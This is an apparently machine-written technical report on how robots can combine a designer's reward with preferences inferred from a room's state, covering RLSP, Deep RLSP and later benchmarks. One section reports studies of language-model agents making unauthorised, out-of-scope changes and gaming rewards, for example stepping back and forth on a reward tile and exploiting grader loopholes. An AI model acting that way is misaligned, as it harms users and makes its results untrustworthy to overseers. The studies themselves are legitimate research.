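# Combining a designer's reward function with preferences inferred from the state of the environment

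## The two sources of reward and the example used throughout

A reward function gives a number to every situation a robot can be in, and the robot chooses its actions to maximise the total. Designers write reward functions to set a task. For example, a robot might get one point for every dish it serves, or for every moment it spends at an assigned location. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by maximising reward, anything the designer leaves out of the function has no influence on what the robot does.

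A robot that starts work in a home or an office can also learn about people's wishes from the place itself, because the people who have lived there have put things where they want them and have mostly taken care not to break them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a robot infer preferences from this state and use them to fill the gaps in the designer's reward. The two sources often conflict, because the designer's reward is for changing something, while the state in which the robot finds the room is mostly evidence for leaving things alone. A robot that gives too much weight to the designer's reward is bold and pursues its task even when this means disturbing what it finds, while one that gives too much weight to the state is conservative and preserves what it finds even when this interferes with the task.

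This report distinguishes three reward functions. The specified reward is the one the designer writes down, which many papers call the proxy reward. The state-inferred reward is the one that best explains how past human action led to the state the robot finds. The true reward is what the person wants. No algorithm has access to the true reward, and researchers write one down for their test environments only to score the robot's behaviour.

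### States, features and returns

The standard model here is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ by taking action a in state s, a reward r(s), and a horizon (the number of steps available). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached the current state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

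Shah and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as whether the vase is broken. If f(s) lists the feature values in state s, and θ (theta) lists one weight for each feature, then

r(s) = θ · f(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

The return of a plan is its reward added up over all its steps. Because the weights stay the same from step to step, they come out of the sum:

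return = θ · (f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … ) = θ · F

For yes-or-no features, F gives the plan's feature counts, which are the number of time steps each feature is present. When chance affects the outcome, the average of F under a policy gives the policy's expected feature counts.

Linearity makes the arithmetic easy, but it also means that two plans with the same feature counts earn the same return, even if they differ in other ways. Neither source can give weight to a property missing from the feature list, so a robot without a "broken vase" feature will not learn to protect vases, however much evidence it gets. Shah and colleagues wrote their features by hand and gave the robot full knowledge of the transition function. They call both assumptions unrealistic, and their experiments use small grid worlds.

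### Alice's room

The following example uses made-up numbers and a simplified version of a room from the experiments of Shah and colleagues. Alice's room has a vase, a black door and a purple door. The robot takes over from Alice at the black door, and she sends it to the purple door. The vase stands on the shortest path between the doors. The robot has 10 steps and can choose from three plans.

| Plan | Steps at purple door | Steps with vase broken | Steps at black door | Specified return | True return |
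|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Short way, through the vase | 7 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 3.4 |
| Way round | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

On the short route, the robot breaks the vase at its second step and reaches the purple door at its fourth. If it goes around the vase, it reaches the door at its sixth step. The black door has a column because the same feature records the position of whoever is acting, first Alice and now the robot.

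The specified reward only gives 1 for each step at the purple door. With the features in the order of the table, its weights are θ_spec = (1, 0, 0). The true reward also subtracts 0.4 for each step with the vase broken, so its weights are (1, −0.4, 0). The short way has the highest return under the specified reward, 7 points. Its true return is 7 − 9 × 0.4 = 3.4, while the way round has a true return of 5. A robot that maximises exactly what the designer wrote therefore breaks the vase and gets Alice 1.6 points less than the way round would.

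The designer would not have needed to know the exact penalty of 0.4. The short way gains two steps at the door but leaves the vase broken for nine, so any penalty above 2/9, or about 0.22 per step, would have sent the robot round. Staying put never beats the way round, however much Alice loves the vase, because the way round also leaves the vase intact. With a penalty of 0.4, staying put is the worst of the three plans, so Alice loses more from a robot that is too conservative than from one that is too bold. If the penalty were above 7/9, or about 0.78 per step, the short way's true return would be negative, and staying put would be better for Alice than the short way.

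### What the designer leaves out

The missing penalty resembles the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence that McCarthy and Hayes (1969) described in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. The problem arises when one tries to state in logic what an action does. A description of a robot that stacks blocks has to include what happens to the block the robot moves and, in some form, that all the other blocks stay where they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) defines the problem as representing the effects of action without spelling out a large number of "intuitively obvious non-effects".

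The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the technical problem in logic "more-or-less solved", but this gives the designer of a reward function little help because the designer's problem is only analogous. A logician wants the robot to predict correctly that an untouched vase stays whole. Alice's robot already predicts correctly that the short way breaks the vase, but its reward gives that outcome zero weight. The designer has failed to write down the frame conditions, which are the aspects of the world that the person wants left unchanged whatever task the robot is doing.

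People forget frame conditions because the world usually satisfies them already, and because there are so many. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot waiter that earns 1 point per dish served, with a discount that favours speed. Because it earns no points for cleaning, the robot might track oil over the furniture in its hurry. It might also knock over the wine cabinet, slide plates into people's glasses, or split dishes into smaller ones to serve more of them. Splitting dishes is an error in the description of the task rather than a forgotten frame condition, and the state of the dining room would do little to correct it.

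Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that a more diligent designer could write everything down. They treat the specified reward as something an agent builds from a message the designer sends, and show that a message of k bits can yield a reward carrying at most k bits of information about the true one. Under their conditions, a very capable agent that maximises a fixed reward over outcomes needs an impractically large number of bits before its behaviour is safe. The theorem concerns catastrophes and extreme competence, so it doesn't prove anything about the vase example, but counting bits this way draws attention to information that the designer does not have to supply.

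### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

The grid worlds date from 2019, but the problem also arises today in language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model acts through tools such as a file system or a mail client. Several studies from 2026 measure how often these agents change things nobody asked them to change.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark in which eleven models each attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares the list with what the agent did. For instance, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage breaks the rules if it also comments on the linked internal ticket. The agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as reaching the goal. The second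 figure is somewhat inflated because it includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and the benchmark sets no goal that it could miss. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised change. The benchmark counts breaches of a narrow permission and does not measure harm. An instruction to seek confirmation cut the breaches by 52 to 71% for three of the models but also lowered their rate of completed goals by 13 to 17 percentage points, a modern example of the trade-off between bold and conservative behaviour.

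Writing down what an agent may touch can help, if someone thinks to do it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless chores, such as tidying a folder in which an old-looking file held the only copy of a system's passwords. They ran 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph stating these limits. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 3.9% to 15.8% for the coding tool Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.0% to 17.1% when it ran GLM-4.6. Qu and colleagues had picked these scenarios by hand, and when they also varied four other properties of the scenarios, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 points. The larger figures therefore describe sensitive cases rather than typical ones.

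The closest match to Alice's vase comes from the programs that grade such agents, since developers also use their verdicts as training rewards. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs on two benchmarks. One task asks the agent to request money from three coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so that one coworker received it twice, and the grader still passed the run. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, such duplicates passed in all six tasks built from two templates. When the form grader in WorkArena, a benchmark of office software, checked once after submission, it passed all 36 runs that filled in a field nobody had mentioned. There were no confirmed cases of a grader wrongly passing an edit that left the requested work wrong or incomplete. Abrich wrote the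 edits after reading the graders' code, so the counts show that the gaps exist but not how common they are. A run with a duplicate request earns the same reward as a correct run, so training on that reward would neither encourage the duplicate nor remove it. Adding a count of new requests to the grader closed the gap, much as a small vase penalty would in Alice's room.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that more training on an incomplete reward did not supply what was missing in the cases they examined. They turned a set of older safety grid worlds into text and compared the reward the model could observe with a hidden score for what the designers intended. In a boat race world, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single reward tile. Their observed reward rose to about 22, while the hidden score ended near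 zero. The evidence on side effects is weaker. In the box-pushing world that tests for them, untrained models showed only a modest gap between the two scores, and Çağatan and Zhao ran no training there.

For code, the evidence does not support the conclusion that agents are far more careless than people. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took successful patches by 18 models, several of them newer than those in the office study, undid the edits one at a time and reran the tests. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the code edits in an average patch were unnecessary, and 89% of the unnecessary edits changed how the program behaved. Human developers' patches to the same projects had slightly more unnecessary code by this measure, but the models' patches had more under a stricter check, so one can say only that the two are roughly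 on a par.

### What the state of the room adds

Shah and Krasheninnikov infer from the unbroken vase that Alice most likely cares about keeping it whole. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she had not cared, she would probably have knocked it over at some point while walking around. The same reasoning explains why doing nothing is often a decent choice for a robot. When people have already arranged a room to suit themselves, most ways of changing it make it worse.

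The strength of such evidence depends on how much effort it takes to produce the observed state. Keeping a vase intact in a busy room takes some care, and few reward functions would lead Alice to take that care unless they rewarded keeping the vase intact. Dust settles on the vase without any effort under almost any reward function, so the robot learns almost nothing from it about whether Alice likes dust. Signs of effort can also reveal tasks. A basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that someone wants apples picked, since someone had to put them in the basket.

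Inferring what Alice cares about is more selective than a general instruction to change as little as possible. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a robot given that instruction and sent for coffee might buy a cup rather than make one, because making it would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee machine. A robot that infers Alice's preferences could use the machine and still avoid the vase.

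To turn this reasoning into a calculation, the robot needs a model of how Alice acts. The usual choice is the noisily rational human, also called Boltzmann-rational, for whom better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes happen. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on in the same noisy way. The probability that Alice chooses a is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

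where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. If two actions differ in value by 0.1, she picks the better one about 52% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. If they differ by 3, she picks it about 95% of the time.

Suppose Alice had two otherwise equally good routes through her room, and one of them would have left the vase broken for nine steps. If she loses 0.4 reward for each step with a broken vase, the routes differ by 3.6, and she takes the safe one with odds of about 37 to 1. If she does not care about the vase, the odds are even. An intact vase is therefore about 97% likely if Alice cares about it, but only 50% likely if she does not.

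In this model, the size of the rewards matters as well as their ratio. Multiplying all of Alice's weights by ten leaves her preferences the same, but she then hardly ever makes a mistake. Designers seldom consider this when they choose the units of a specified reward, which causes difficulty when a robot has to add that reward to one inferred from behaviour.

The robot must also infer Alice's preferences without watching her choose. It sees only the initial state, s₀, which is the last state of her earlier activity and the first of the robot's.

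## Inferring preferences from the state the robot finds

The robot has not seen what Alice did, so it has to consider everything she might have done. Shah and Krasheninnikov begin with a method that goes through every possible reward function, simulates how Alice would act if she had it, and keeps the ones under which she would plausibly leave the room as the robot finds it. This method would take far too long to run. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), an algorithm by Shah and colleagues, uses the same idea but can run in a practical amount of time, at least for a small grid world.

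### Two hypotheses about the vase

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses: Alice is careful with the vase, or she is indifferent to it. Before the robot arrived she made five trips past it. With made-up numbers, an indifferent Alice leaves the vase intact with probability 0.7 on each trip, and a careful Alice with probability 0.99. The chance that the vase survives all five trips is then

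p(intact | careful) = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

p(intact | indifferent) = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, about 5.7. Bayes' rule multiplies the robot's earlier odds by this ratio. If the robot started with even odds that Alice is careful, its odds are now about 5.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 85%. If it started with a probability of 10%, it now has a probability of about 39%.

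Each trip multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.7, or about 1.41, so ten trips would give a ratio of 32. A broken vase would be stronger evidence than an intact one. The probability of finding it broken is 0.832 if Alice is indifferent and 0.049 if she is careful, so the odds would be 17 to 1 for indifference.

If the vase is instead in a corner that Alice passes on only one trip in a hundred, her chance of leaving it intact on any one trip rises to 0.997 if she is indifferent and 0.9999 if she is careful. Over five trips the likelihood ratio is 1.015, which raises the probability that she is careful from 0.5 to only 0.504, so the robot learns almost nothing from finding the vase intact.

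### The probability of a state

RLSP replaces the two hypotheses with a continuous range of reward weights θ, and the survival chances with a model of everything Alice could have done. A past, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions that begins in some state s_start, a fixed number of steps before the robot arrives, and ends in s₀. The probability of a past is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the chance that Alice picks the action and the chance that the action leads to the next state:

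p(τ | θ) = p(s_start) × Π π_t(a_t | s_t, θ) T(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

The robot observes only where the past ended, so RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all τ that end in s₀

The sum includes pasts in which Alice walked around the vase, pasts in which she never went near it, and unlikely ones in which she wandered about and happened not to hit it.

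The action probabilities π come from the model of a noisily rational human, which needs a value Q for each action. RLSP computes these values backwards from the last step:

Q_t(s, a) = θ · f(s) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V_t+1(s′)

V_t(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_t(s, a))

The first line defines the value of an action, Q, as the reward of the present state plus the average value of the states the action may lead to. The second defines the value of a state, V, which is zero after the last step. In ordinary planning, a state is worth as much as its best action. Here the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum, so V is called a soft value. With two actions worth 3 and 0, the soft value is 3.05. With two actions worth 3 each, it is 3.69, because a person who makes mistakes does better where several actions are good. The probability of an action is then exp(Q − V), which is the formula for the noisily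 rational human from the previous section.

RLSP sums over the pasts that could have led to a state. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead treats the state as an option that Alice picked from all possible states. It averages the return over all the pasts that end in a state, and makes the state's probability proportional to the exponential of that average. The two methods can rank states differently. Suppose that two pasts, with returns of 10 and 0, lead to one state, and a single past with a return of 6 leads to another. In a deterministic world with one starting state, RLSP makes the first state about 55 times as likely as the second, because a sensible person would take the past worth 10. Averaging gives the past worth 0 equal weight, and makes the second state 2.7 times as likely as the first. RLSP seems to model a room better, since Alice chose her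 actions one at a time rather than choosing among finished rooms.

### Finding the weights

RLSP looks for the weights that make s₀ most probable. It starts from some θ, works out which small change would raise ln p(s₀ | θ) fastest, makes that change and repeats. The direction of the change is the gradient:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

One derives it by taking the gradient of the sum over pasts term by term, using the identity ∇p = p ∇ln p, and dividing by p(s₀ | θ). The first factor is the probability of a past, given the state the robot found and the current guess at θ. The second is the gradient that inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from observed behaviour) would use if the robot had watched that past. RLSP thus averages these gradients over every past that Alice might have had, weighting each by the probability of that past.

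For a single past in a world without chance, the inner gradient is a difference between two sets of feature counts:

∇ ln p(τ | θ) = (feature counts of τ) − (expected feature counts from s_start under θ)

The second term appears because the gradient of the soft value V equals the expected feature counts from that state onwards. When actions have random outcomes, Shah and colleagues add a term that corrects for luck, since Alice did not know how her action would turn out when she chose it.

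The two equally good routes from the previous section illustrate the formula. One leaves the vase broken for nine steps, and the other leaves it whole. If the current weight on a broken vase is 0, Alice takes each route half the time, so the expected count of steps with the vase broken is 4.5. The robot finds the vase intact, so Alice must have taken the safe route, which has a count of 0. The gradient is therefore 0 − 4.5 = −4.5, which lowers the weight. At a weight of −0.4, Alice takes the harmful route only 2.7% of the time, and the gradient has shrunk to −0.24.

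The gradient never reaches zero, however, because a heavier penalty always makes the intact vase slightly more probable, so without a further constraint the penalty would grow forever. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior over the weights, which treats small weights as more likely than large ones. A prior centred at zero with standard deviation σ adds −θ/σ² to the gradient, which pulls each weight towards zero. In the example, the total gradient is now zero at a weight of −0.35 if σ is 1 and −0.48 if σ is 2. The evidence determines the weight's sign, but its size depends partly on the programmer's choice of σ, which matters when the robot adds the inferred reward to another one.

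RLSP uses dynamic programming because there are too many possible pasts to list one by one. Five possible actions over twenty steps give about 95 trillion sequences. The algorithm moves forward one time step at a time and stores, for every state, the probability of being there and a running total of the gradients of the paths that lead there. The computation therefore grows with the number of states and steps, not the number of paths.

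The result is a single set of weights, with no measure of how uncertain they are. With the two routes, the intact vase is about as likely under a penalty of 1 per step (0.9999) as under a penalty of 0.4 (0.973). Shah and colleagues also describe a variant that returns the whole posterior, the probability of every θ given s₀. It draws weights from the prior, scores them by p(s₀ | θ) p(θ), and proposes a nearby set. It moves to the new set if the score is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old. After many rounds, the weights it has visited are a sample from the posterior. In early trials this was slower and noisier than the gradient method, and the researchers did not pursue it. They also reduced each sample to its mean, which discarded the information about uncertainty.

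### Where Alice started and how long she was there

In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the vase stands in the corner, far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. When the robot knows that Alice started in the bottom left corner, every plausible route she could have taken misses the vase, so RLSP gives a broken vase a weight near zero and the robot walks through it. Two simpler methods that penalise changes to the room both leave the vase intact, because they don't take into account what Alice did.

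RLSP also spares the vase if the robot does not know where Alice started and treats every starting state as equally likely. Some of the possible pasts begin at the purple door, from which the shortest path to the black door runs through the vase. Alice must have avoided the vase in those pasts, so the robot learns a penalty for breaking it. Not knowing where Alice started helped the robot here, but this was partly luck, because it learned the penalty from pasts that never happened.

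In the other grid worlds, uncertainty about the start mostly weakened the inferred weights without changing the robot's behaviour. The penalty for a broken vase in the ordinary room became smaller, because in many of the additional possible pasts Alice had no opportunity to break it. In a world with apple trees, where the robot finds two apples in a basket, the weight on collected apples fell because one or both might have been there already. When the start was known, RLSP wrongly inferred a slight liking for carpets, because Alice usually crossed one in the few pasts that fitted the room. Uncertainty about the start reduced that weight to about zero.

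The robot's assumption about how many steps Alice has been acting for matters more. Shah and colleagues tested RLSP with wrong values for this duration. They left the starting state unknown because a known start and a wrong duration often contradict each other. When the assumed duration was too short, Alice's reward stayed uncertain, since one or two actions could serve many purposes.

Overestimating how long Alice has been acting affects inferences about prohibitions and tasks differently. A vase that has supposedly survived 100 steps is stronger evidence of care than one that has survived ten, for the same reason that ten trips gave a higher likelihood ratio than five. But if Alice had 100 steps and picked only two apples, she cannot have wanted apples much, so the robot has little reason to pick them. In another environment, a toy train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and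 the robot finds it running with one battery used. If Alice had been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to insert that battery. Hardly any reward function would lead her to do that, so the robot's inference becomes less accurate.

When the robot assumed the wrong duration, its performance fell, but only to roughly what the specified reward alone would have achieved. Shah and colleagues warn that this result may hold only in grid worlds. People make long plans with many stages, and a robot that assumes too short a period may see only the middle of a plan.

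RLSP treats s₀ as the end of Alice's plan, which is convenient but often false. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) drops this assumption and infers a person's goal from one snapshot, which may come partway through the journey. The method also keeps explicit probabilities for where the person started, and its uncertainty about the goal resembles that of human observers. It infers goals such as which gem someone is walking towards, but not which things to leave alone.

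Alice may also still be learning how to get what she wants. If she breaks vases by accident, a robot that assumes she is competent would infer that she doesn't care about them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people whose behaviour is poor at first and improves over time. They prove that some methods can recover such a person's reward, and that in other cases no method can guarantee it. Their observer watches the person act throughout, so a robot that sees only the final state has a harder problem.

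### Why RLSP needs dynamics and features

A single state is very little data, and RLSP can learn from it only because the robot already knows a lot. Most importantly, it knows the dynamics, meaning what each action does and what happens without any action. If the robot did not know that a vase breaks when someone walks into it and does not mend itself, an intact vase would not suggest that anyone had taken care to avoid it. If it did not know that dust settles by itself, it might conclude that Alice likes dusty vases.

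The toy train example shows the benefit of this knowledge. The train moves constantly along its track, and the robot arrives when it is at one particular position. RLSP gives that position no weight, since the train would have got there whatever Alice wanted. When a different method penalised every departure from the observed features, the robot immediately stepped on the train, because a broken train stays where it is.

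The environment's dynamics also limit what the robot can learn. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there. A robot that correctly traces the oxygen to other causes will not infer that people want it.

The features are just as necessary. If the reward could be any function of the state, the best explanation of s₀ would be that Alice wanted exactly s₀, with one point for that state and nothing for any other. That reward would stop the robot from doing anything. With a short list of features, RLSP must explain the room through properties that other states share, such as broken vases, so what it infers carries over to situations the robot has not met.

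### Deep RLSP

Dynamic programming requires listing every state, which is possible for a grid world but not for a body with continuously moving joints. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the full sum over pasts with a sample of likely ones. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, generates the sample by simulating backwards from s₀. One neural network predicts which action led to the present state, and a second predicts the state before that action. Alternating between them produces a possible past.

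Each update of the reward then has three steps. Deep RLSP simulates backwards from s₀ and counts the features along the way. From the states it reaches, it simulates forwards with a policy that is good under the current reward, and counts the features again. It then changes the weights by the backward counts minus the forward counts. Suppose the current guess is that Alice likes breaking vases. The backward simulations start from a state with an intact vase, so they include an intact vase, but in the forward simulations she breaks it. The update therefore lowers the reward for broken vases. The updates stop once the backward and forward counts match.

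The features also come from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to encode each state as 30 numbers and reconstruct the state from them. It trains on recordings of the simulated body moving at random, so nobody has to write features by hand. Lindner and colleagues learned the features separately from the reward because one state contains too little information for learning both, and a network that learned them together could end up with a useless reward for being in exactly s₀.

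In the first experiments, Deep RLSP used the handwritten features and reproduced the behaviour of exact RLSP in all of the old grid worlds. The baseline, AverageFeatures, ignores the past and rewards the robot for having the same features as s₀. It failed in several worlds, though its failure in the vase room had a trivial cause. The feature there counts broken vases, and the baseline gave it no weight because the count in s₀ is zero. A count of unbroken vases would probably have worked.

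The main tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator with jointed figures such as a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. Lindner and colleagues trained a reference policy on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs, and gave Deep RLSP only those states. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored that policy on the true reward. The table shows average scores over three runs.

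| Task | Reference policy | Deep RLSP, 1 state | AverageFeatures, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | AverageFeatures, 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 335 | 3 |
| Cheetah, run forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah, run backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 47 | 159 |
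| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 2,998 | 3,103 |

From one state, Deep RLSP reached 35% of the reference score for running forward and 43% for running backward, without receiving a reward. But AverageFeatures reached 93% for running backward, so this task could be learned without simulating the past. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, a blog post about the same work, Lindner and Shah (2021) note that a MuJoCo state includes joint speeds as well as positions. A state that shows a cheetah moving backward at speed therefore already describes most of the task.

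A second baseline, Waypoints, rewards the figure for being close to any of the observed states and did much worse than either. With ten states, it scored below zero on both running tasks. GAIL, an established imitation method that also received the reference policy's actions, balanced the pendulum perfectly but failed to make the cheetah run.

The pendulum is the only task in the table on which Deep RLSP clearly beat AverageFeatures, and that result is fragile. Its standard error is 299, which one good run and two failures would produce. The pendulum also falls over so quickly under random movement that Lindner and colleagues had to add recordings of an expert balancing it to the training data.

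Better evidence for simulating the past comes from teaching the simulated cheetah two unusual skills, balancing on its front leg and leaping. AverageFeatures and Waypoints produced nothing like either skill. Deep RLSP learned a rough version of balancing from a single state, with occasional falls, but needed 50 states to match the leaps closely. Lindner and colleagues suspect that a slow, balanced posture contains more information about the behavior that led to it than a single moment in mid-air does. They judged these results by watching videos, because the skills have no true reward and the numerical measure they tried was inconclusive.

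The backward simulations covered at most ten steps, far too few for the history of a lived-in room. Runs of up to 30 steps gave worse results, apparently because errors accumulated with each guess about the previous state. For the two skills, the inferred rewards led to good behaviour when the policy optimised them lightly, but to erratic leaps or forward flips when it optimised them hard. A capable planner given such a reward is therefore likely to exploit errors in it.

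These experiments also differ from Alice's room in that the figure that learned from the states had the same body and task as the figure that produced them, which makes this a form of imitation. Lindner and Shah list as an open problem how one agent can infer preferences from a state that others have shaped.

### Recent work with arrangements, habits and demonstrations

Recent work on household robots mostly relies on language models for general knowledge about homes instead of simulating the past. The closest to inferring preferences from a state is PARSEC, a benchmark introduced in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025). For the benchmark, 72 people each made six arrangements of household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges, cabinets, dressers and shelves. A program then had to place the missing objects in a partly filled arrangement,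 using the objects already in place (the counterpart of s₀), the same person's five other arrangements, or both.

ConSOR, which uses only the current arrangement, put 37% of the objects where the person had put them. A version of the language-model system TidyBot that used one earlier arrangement got 44%. Ramachandruni and Chernova's new system, ContextSortLM, used both sources and got 59%. But the systems differ in more than their evidence. ConSOR is a small specially trained network, while the other two run on GPT-4, and an older system with access to both sources but no language model got only 23%. More tellingly, ConSOR and TidyBot made similar numbers of errors once eight or more objects were in place. This suggests that a robot can learn about as much from a well-filled shelf as from one earlier arrangement, but little from an almost empty shelf.

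People were also less consistent than rules written by programmers. They put the same kind of object in different places on different occasions, so a robot that saw only s₀ could not tell whether an object's position reflected a firm preference or was one of several acceptable positions.

*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four features that such a robot could use: whether a place is practical, whether it is convenient given the person's habits, whether the things in it belong together, and whether people would commonly expect to find the object there. Convenience is the hardest to infer from a single state because it depends on how often the person reaches for the object.

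Demonstrations show the actions and their order, which a state leaves out. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) gave models three recordings of a simulated person's behaviour and a vague new instruction, such as to prepare an apple, and asked which of the person's preferences applied. Using written records of the scenes and actions, GPT-5.5 named the right preference 85% of the time, compared with 50% when it had no recordings and relied on common sense alone.

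The average combines two kinds of preference with very different results. For rules about where things go and how to handle them, GPT-5.5 scored 92% with the recordings and 82% without, so most of its score did not depend on information about this person. For preferences about order, such as wiping a surface before putting things on it, it scored 78% with the recordings and 19% without. A robot that finds a clean counter with groceries on it could perhaps infer the first kind of preference, but the final state usually doesn't show the second.

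Acting on a preference was easier for the models than inferring it. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 the preference, its plans differed from the correct ones by about 5 edits on average, compared with 14 when it planned directly from the recordings. Asking it to write down the preference before planning reduced the average from 14 to about 7. Models that worked from video were worse at inferring preferences (Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58%), so perception is a large part of the difficulty for a robot with cameras.

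Even a long record of behaviour doesn't show everything a person wants. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a person's phone, divides the details missing from a request into those an agent can recover from past activity, such as stable habits, and those it can only get by asking, such as present circumstances. The same division applies to Alice's room, where an intact vase is evidence of how she usually treats vases but not of what she wants the robot to do at the purple door today.

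## Why the two rewards disagree

A robot that maximises only the reward inferred from s₀ will usually stand still. RLSP looks for weights under which Alice's activity would have ended in s₀, so those weights very probably give s₀ the highest reward of any state, as Shah and colleagues point out. The robot starts in s₀, so if doing nothing is an option, it has little reason to act.

### The preference for the status quo

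A simple case shows where this preference comes from. Suppose Alice makes a single move, which can take her to any of several states, and the robot finds the one she chose. The model of the noisily rational human gives

p(s₀ | θ) = exp(θ · f(s₀)) / Σ exp(θ · f(s))

where the sum runs over the states she could have reached. With a Gaussian prior centred at zero, the most probable weights satisfy

θ = σ² × (f(s₀) − average of f(s) under θ)

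For a yes-or-no feature, the average lies between 0 and 1, so the weight is never negative if s₀ has the feature and never positive if s₀ lacks it. Therefore, no other state can score higher than s₀.

This example uses four equally reachable states in Alice's room. Alice is either at the black door or elsewhere, and the vase is either whole or broken. With σ = 2, the reward weights are about +1.04 for the black door and −1.04 for a broken vase. Over the robot's ten steps, staying put earns 10.4, the route around the vase earns 0, and the short route, which breaks the vase, earns −9.4.

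One exception is a feature that counts something, since another state can have a higher count. In the apple world, RLSP gives apples in the basket a positive weight, so the robot picks more apples even though the specified reward is zero. Another exception is a state that doesn't last without help, like the toy train that needs a new battery. Shah and colleagues doubt that this initiative is always welcome, since the robot may carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

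An instruction, by contrast, is evidence that Alice wants something to change. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe chores as ways people want their homes to differ from how they are now. Alice has no reason to ask for what she already has, so her instructions tend to concern the features on which s₀ is a poor guide to her wishes. The disagreement is therefore predictable, which is also a reason to distrust a prior under which her reward is likely to resemble the specified one.

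### Five cases that look like conflict

The vase is the easiest case. Its weight of zero in the specified reward is an oversight, while the fact that it is still intact is evidence that people prefer it unbroken, so the preference inferred from the state should take priority.

If Alice asks a robot to clean her messy room, her instruction should take priority over the preferences inferred from the mess. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean, so his room doesn't show how clean he would like it. Suppose a clean room is worth 3 to Alice this evening, but the time she would lose by cleaning it is worth 5. She then cleans with a probability of only 12%. A robot that saw many such evenings, and had no feature for her time, would conclude that a clean room is worth −2 to her. She asks the robot to clean because its time is worth much less to her than her own. The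 robot should still use the state to decide how to clean, for example whether to throw away the papers on her desk.

Sometimes the state shows a task that Alice has not finished. If she was standing at the black door only because she had an errand there, the robot has no reason to stay and should follow the instruction. Boxes packed for a house move are a harder case. Because RLSP treats s₀ as the end of Alice's plan, a robot that arrives the day before she moves may infer that she likes boxes in her living room. It should still load the van if she asks. If she only asks it to tidy up, it should leave the boxes packed because she needs them the next day, but it shouldn't bring them back once she has moved. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* offers a partial remedy, since its method assumes that the snapshot is equally likely to come from any point along the person's path. In one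 of its test worlds, someone spelling a word with letter blocks is interrupted, for example by a fire alarm.

The inference from the state can also be wrong. If a robot that doesn't know where dust comes from has concluded that Alice likes dusty vases, and she asks it to dust the shelf, it should follow the instruction. The atmosphere is a worse problem because a household instruction doesn't mention it. RLSP infers no wish to keep the oxygen, and since people add carbon dioxide to the air, it might even infer that they want more of it. Neither the instruction nor the inference is a good guide here, so the robot needs another source of information about what people breathe. A crude penalty on all changes would do better than RLSP because it protects the air regardless of who or what produced it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important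 one for more capable systems.

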